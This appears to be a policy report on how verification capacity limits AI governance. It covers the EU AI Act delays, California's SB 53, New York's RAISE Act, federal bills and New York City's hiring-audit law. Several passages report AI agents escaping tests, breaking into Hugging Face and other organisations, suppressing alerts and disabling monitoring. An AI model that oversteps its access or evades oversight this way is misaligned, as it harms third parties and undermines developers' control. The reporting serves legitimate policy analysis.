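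The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but regulators may find some operators as hard to reach as US-based Clearview, which ignored European fines. The companies that help users find such tools are easier to reach. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the ban's first day, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep nudification apps off their platforms.

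## The European Union's postponed AI Act duties

The Digital Omnibus, which added the ban on nudification tools to the EU's AI Act, also postponed the Act's most detailed duties, which apply to high-risk AI systems. The stated reason was that the means of checking compliance were not ready. Most of these duties had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect.

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, or if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

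### How a company shows that it complies

Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, a company that sells, for example, software for ranking job applicants must identify and reduce the risks to applicants and examine its training data for bias. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give employers usable instructions. A person must be able to overrule the rankings, and the software must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells.

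These duties apply before any harm occurs, but the company checks its own compliance. It signs a declaration that the software conforms, registers it in an EU database and can start selling it before any outsider has examined it. Of the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can need assessment by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. Many products that contain AI also go through a notified body, because older product law requires it. After a system goes on sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order the company to fix or withdraw the system.

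The Act gives no number for an appropriate level of accuracy. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if one does, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each finished standard against the Act. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

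### What was ready

| Part of the system | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | April 2025, then August 2025 | One with legal effect since 14 October 2026, the rest unfinished that month |
| Notified bodies | None for a minimum number | Number designated for AI unclear |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 member states on the Commission's register in April 2026 |

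The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed both the original and extended deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The standard they have finished, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Providers can use it to organise their work, but they still have no harmonised standard for how accurate hiring software must be or how to test it for bias.

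In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary step to speed up the work. National members normally comment on a draft and then hold a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a new procedure in which a draft with a positive result in the comment round skips the vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next edition. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. CMS reports that several members of the responsible committee warned of serious unintended consequences and a loss of consensus. The warning matters because the people who write a standard decide, in practice, how much accuracy is enough. In late November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure this work is more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance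 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The supply of notified bodies depends on national governments. An organisation can become one only after a national authority has verified its competence, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains, so a country without such an authority cannot approve any. In August 2025, organisations that test medical devices were already warning of delays for this reason, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated for AI since then.

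The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), temporarily lets bodies approved under older product law assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions. This permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026 and ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for such products begin. Bodies that want to do these assessments once they are compulsory will therefore need a separate designation for AI.

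Missing standards can also increase the demand for notified bodies. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, and the Omnibus confirms that this option remains open for products containing high-risk AI. A manufacturer with no standard to follow may have to hire a notified body instead.

National authorities were late too. *Only 8 of 27 EU Member States Are Ready* (2026), a Machine Herald article written by an AI model, takes its count from the Commission's public register in April 2026. Pursuit gives the same figure for the legal deadline eight months earlier, so either almost nothing had changed or Pursuit used a later count. Agent Liability EU, a less authoritative source than the register, counted six countries as finished that April and three as nearly finished. France, Germany and the Netherlands were in neither group.

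Germany's Federal Network Agency became responsible for supervising the AI Act on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had still not named its supervisor a week later. No later count for the whole EU seems to be available.

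These counts do not show whether an authority has the money and staff to inspect anything. Budgets would be hard to compare anyway, because countries divide the work differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus gave all the main tasks to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland spread them over several authorities. In Germany, the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* welcomed the choice of a single lead agency but called for its capacity to be built up quickly. The association represents testing companies, which would gain business from stricter checks.

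### What the postponement changed

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer than this. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software released in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied to it under the old timetable. Companies update software often, but to enforce the limit on design changes, an inspector would have to notice a change and judge whether it was significant.

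Until December 2027, a company that sells badly tested hiring software violates none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the software and its users, but regulators cannot enforce the high-risk requirements before they take effect, however much staff and access they have. The EU postponed the requirements because it had limited capacity to verify compliance, so governance is now also limited by a lack of rules in force.

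### Missing infrastructure or political pressure

In the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards, common specifications and guidance and in setting up national authorities. It adds that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much, and that companies need support to reduce the risk that countries interpret the rules differently.

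The timing supports this explanation, because CEN and CENELEC had missed both of their deadlines before the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Without a standard, a small company would have had to guess what "an appropriate level of accuracy" meant, and many countries had no authority it could ask.

But the institutions that argued for the delay were partly responsible for the problem. The Commission can write common specifications itself when standards are late, and it also writes the guidance. National governments voted for the delay in the Council, although many had failed to appoint the authorities whose absence helped to justify it. Governments can appoint an authority by passing a law and funding it, without any scientific advance.

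The Omnibus also makes several permanent changes that would not have been needed if the only problem were missing infrastructure, such as late standards. It largely removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements and places it under machinery law, which the Commission must amend to provide comparable protection. It narrows the definition of a safety component. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to help them learn about it.

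AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, European data protection authorities warned that delay would be a step backwards, and civil society groups saw it as a threat to fundamental rights. Neither website is a strong source. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that The New York Times, which interviewed more than 20 people about governments and AI, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act.

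Legislators who wanted only to weaken the Act would have been unlikely to add the nudification ban or give the Commission more systems to supervise. If the standards and authorities had been ready in 2025, the original dates would probably have survived, because the main argument for moving them would not have applied. The machinery exemption might well have passed anyway. Missing infrastructure therefore better explains the delay, and political pressure better explains the permanent changes. Political priorities also help to explain why some of the infrastructure was missing.

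### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025 their providers have had to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office can demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

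No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. The code is a practical guide to compliance, but companies that follow it are not legally presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety and security of the most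 advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. A provider that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

In September a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU had just postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, so "fully enforced" was an exaggeration.

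In the two most important cases, AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

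It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which the New York Times described as a murky area for enforcement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the Commission's powers extend to such incidents. Google has since disclosed that one of its Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, so the question affects more than two developers. If the exemption applies, the rules will limit the AI Office no matter how many engineers it hires.

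If the exemption does not apply, the AI Office will have to judge whether the companies' precautions were adequate. Stan puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 in September. These are probably the same team, which is less than a tenth the size of Ofcom's online safety staff, although Ofcom's job is much broader. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the Act was not at the level he wanted.

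The Omnibus also increases the AI Office's workload by making the Office the main supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If one of those systems needs outside approval before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. The recitals call for adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

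### Whether capacity should come first

People who want verification capacity before rules can point to the high-risk chapter as a warning. The EU wrote detailed duties in 2024, found two years later that it could not apply them as planned, and postponed them after careful companies had already spent money preparing. The order in which the standards were finished may also indicate a gap in methods, since the first covers management procedures, which are easier to agree on than a test for bias or a threshold for accuracy.

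But the missing capacity would probably not have appeared without the Act. The Commission requested the standards because a law was coming, and EN 18286 has the AI Act in its title. A testing organisation has little reason to hire AI specialists until customers need its approval, and a government has little reason to fund inspectors for a law that does not exist.

A deadline creates this demand only if companies expect it to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing costs a company €200,000 and being unprepared when the duties begin would cost it €500,000. Preparing is worthwhile if the company thinks the deadline has more than a 40 percent chance of holding. A company that was 90 percent confident before the Omnibus would have prepared, but if the postponement has reduced its confidence to 30 percent, it will wait. When many companies wait, testing organisations have fewer customers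 and hire fewer people, which makes another postponement more likely.

The EU could have kept more pressure on companies to comply by postponing only the penalties. It did this for general-purpose models, whose providers had duties for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Mätzler says the office was very cooperative in that period, and that its first requests showed it expected providers to have used the time to prepare. This would be harder with high-risk systems, because they come from many more companies, including small ones, and 27 countries share the supervision. Still, a company would have had to document its hiring software from August 2026, and an inspector appointed later could have read that documentation.

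The legislators chose fixed start dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. Tying them to publication would have avoided enforcing rules before companies knew how to follow them, but slow drafting could then have postponed the law indefinitely. The legislators also asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. Its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed duties begins. If the main standards are still unfinished then, companies will be able to seek another delay with the same argument that won them the first.

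## New laws for frontier developers in the United States

American consumer law lets a state sue a developer over its past actions or statements. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have added laws for the companies that train the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The best argument for such laws concerns catastrophes.

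### Harms too large to compensate

General American law does not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and damages awarded after an attack would not undo the deaths it caused.

Defenders of existing law can reply that a company that expects to pay damages for carelessness or a defective design has a reason to test its models before they cause harm. The company also probably knows better than a legislature which tests are worth the money.

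This reply assumes the company could pay for the harm. Let $H$ be the harm from a catastrophe and $W$ the value of everything the company owns. Let $p_0$ be the yearly probability of the catastrophe without some precaution and $p_1$ the probability with it. The precaution is worth $(p_0-p_1)H$ to society. Under strict liability it saves the company only $(p_0-p_1)\min(H,W)$, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Under negligence law it saves more, $p_0\min(H,W)$, because a careful company owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens.

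Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would be $1 trillion and the company has $100 billion in assets. A precaution costing $300 million a year would cut the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, reducing the expected harm by $500 million a year. The company's expected liability would fall by only $50 million a year under strict liability and $100 million under negligence. A company that looked only at its expected costs would therefore skip the precaution in both cases, even if victims could always prove their claims.

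Liability still gives developers some incentive to guard against catastrophes, since many precautions prevent small accidents as well as large ones. A developer that secures its test environment to avoid paying for a break-in at one company also makes a worse attack less likely. The incentive is weakest for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but only up to what insurers can pay.

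A duty that applies before harm occurs could fill this gap if it required the right precautions and the penalty for ignoring them were large enough. The state laws mostly let developers choose which precautions to take.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack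 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company sets the thresholds and can change them, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

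With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It also sends confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that results in death or injury
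- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They differ mainly in how the states administer them.

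| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
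| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |

California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that would have to pay it, although penalties for several violations could add up. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

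New York's new office is the larger innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department will have broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. According to a summary of the bill by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay its administrative costs. The Act therefore funds staff to read what companies submit, and the office could use its rule-making power to ask for more.

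### Who could discover a breach

| Duty under SB 53 | Who could discover a breach | What would limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and a report on each new model | Anyone | A complete report can still be wrong |
| Follow the framework | Safety staff, or the Attorney General with a subpoena | Vague promises and unreliable tests |
| Send summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | It sees only the company's summary |
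| Report critical incidents | Staff, victims or members of the public | The company may not notice an incident |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Safety staff, or the Attorney General with a subpoena | Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the law does not give it any power to inspect a model or demand documents. The Attorney General can use the investigative powers he has under other laws, and only he can sue for penalties under SB 53. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

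Even determining which developers the law covers depends on company records, because outsiders cannot easily count the operations used in training. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify them.

As a result, much depends on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous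 internal reporting channel.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but it helps less when an engineer on another team sees a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

### Two allegations about OpenAI's framework

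In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its wording ambiguous. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

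An investigator with full access would have to decide what the framework meant. If OpenAI's reading is right, the result depends on a measurement that nobody can yet make reliably, which is a verification constraint. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the investigator only has to check whether the safeguards were in place. Much of the difficulty comes from letting a company write its own rule, which it can make hard to break or hard to interpret.

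The Midas Project's later allegation can be checked without any measurement. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and in it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

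OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, though SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results. Anyone can compare the promise with the published reports, so if the Midas Project reads the law correctly, the remaining step is for the Attorney General to act.

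After the February allegation, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December, and no one can be penalized under the RAISE Act until it takes effect.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's best-known case against a frontier developer relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

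One reason may be how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. The attack killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The category for deceptive models might apply to some of the conduct, but lawyers could argue over whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. After the attack, even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

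The suit is good evidence that existing law can cover dangerous testing. Bonta did not have to wait for a catastrophe to ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, but he could act only after an attack on a third party. The fines are also small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, although, as in Florida's case, a different way of counting could raise it greatly.

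During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California therefore used its legal power to obtain information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents in detail.

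OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson saying the state has singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards.

A wider reporting duty would have brought many of these incidents to the state's attention sooner, but it would not have revealed those OpenAI had missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report.

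Boone also describes a case closer to the law's definition. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If this involved deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether it did so, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish only anonymised totals.

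California seems to recognize that it needs technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, but it is harder to tell how many people in his office could examine an agent's logs.

### What the state bills lost before they passed

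Both state laws began as more demanding bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal risks confidential, and limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. Without that last change, a loss of control that injured nobody might have been reportable.

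*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of New York's bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Hochul instead said she changed the bill because it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the requirements for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

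California also dropped an audit requirement before enacting its law. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly explained that the requirement would not start until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. A shortage of verifiers was thus a reason for delay, as it was with Europe's high-risk duties.

### The proposals in Congress

Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that companies have begun to adopt a self-regulatory framework that President Trump laid out. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three legislative proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

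| Proposal | What it would require of developers | Distinctive check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports, but no binding federal safety standards | Outside auditors |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Review before every such release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

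The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along in public debate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The audit requirement comes from that version, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and Trahan has since revised the bill. In a Capitol Releases press release, Andrew Freedman of Fathom supports the bill because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The bill would therefore mainly add people to do the checking, which fits the claim that verification capacity limits AI safety governance.

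According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden so much state law. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

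Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The government's power to block models under this draft is the weakest of the four, because a government that could not yet measure a danger well would still have to prove it was catastrophic and imminent.

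The proposals also differ in what happens when the regulator has too few staff. If a developer may release a model unless the government objects, an overworked agency lets dangerous models through. If the developer needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act, the same agency holds up safe models too, and companies will press it to approve models without proper review. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says another proposed pre-release check would be effective only if the federal testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

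The SAFE AI Act deals with the staffing problem most directly, by placing evaluators where the evidence is. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, which would give the government time to hire the evaluators but leave oversight of the next few generations of models to the states.

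## New York City's bias-audit law and the market for AI audits

Since 2023, New York City has required independent audits of software that screens job applicants, a simpler kind of AI than the FRONTIER Act would cover. It was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's experience shows that the effect of an audit law depends heavily on who decides whether it applies, who pays the auditor and whether anyone reads the result.

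### Who has to comply

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them.

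The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies only to jobs located at an office in the city at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to such an office. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The company that sells the software has no duties under the law, although it may arrange an audit that its customers share.

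The most important limit is in the department's rules, which cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore outside the law, but it would need an audit if it gave the score slightly more weight.

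A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to about $547,000.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. For software that selects applicants, it is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

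Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, of which these are four of the fourteen combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
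| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate, so every other group's rate is divided by theirs. For Black men, 42.0 divided by 52.2 gives 0.806. American employment lawyers often use 0.8 as a warning level, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but doesn't prove it.

In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. There are only 17 of them in the data, so if the software had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are this unstable, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Native American women make up 0.7 percent, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio in the example low enough to raise legal concern.

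The example also contains an error. A separate table by race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, half of them selected, which gives a ratio of 0.97. But the combined groups contain only 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the software selected 172, which gives a ratio of 0.84. A group cannot have a selection rate of 50 percent if its men and women both have rates of about 43 or 44 percent. Anyone can find the mistake with basic arithmetic, but the law doesn't require anyone to check a real audit for such mistakes.

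Some software scores applicants without selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 140 men and 60 women, the interview rates are 14 and 6 percent, a ratio of 0.43.

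Combining data from different jobs can hide bias in a similar way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, where women were 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. These totals show no significant disparity, but the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. New York's rules set only a minimum, so an auditor could break the results down by type of job. The rules also let several employers pool their data even if they used the software to fill different kinds of jobs.

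### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a jobseeker's perspective about four months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

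Nobody knows how many of the employers had to comply, so the study does not show that 95 percent of them broke the law. *Applied and Filtered* mistakenly cites the study as covering 391 "covered employers", although 124 of them had no job opening in the city at the time. Others may not have used such software, may have decided that their recruiters' judgement outweighed it, or may have posted the report where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer violated the law.

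Consumer Reports helped ask the employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software. These answers show that employers had thought about the definition, but not how many had applied it correctly.

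The published results were surprisingly good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, and auditors had used the 2 percent rule to leave out about a fifth of the ratios. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed its report before the students began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

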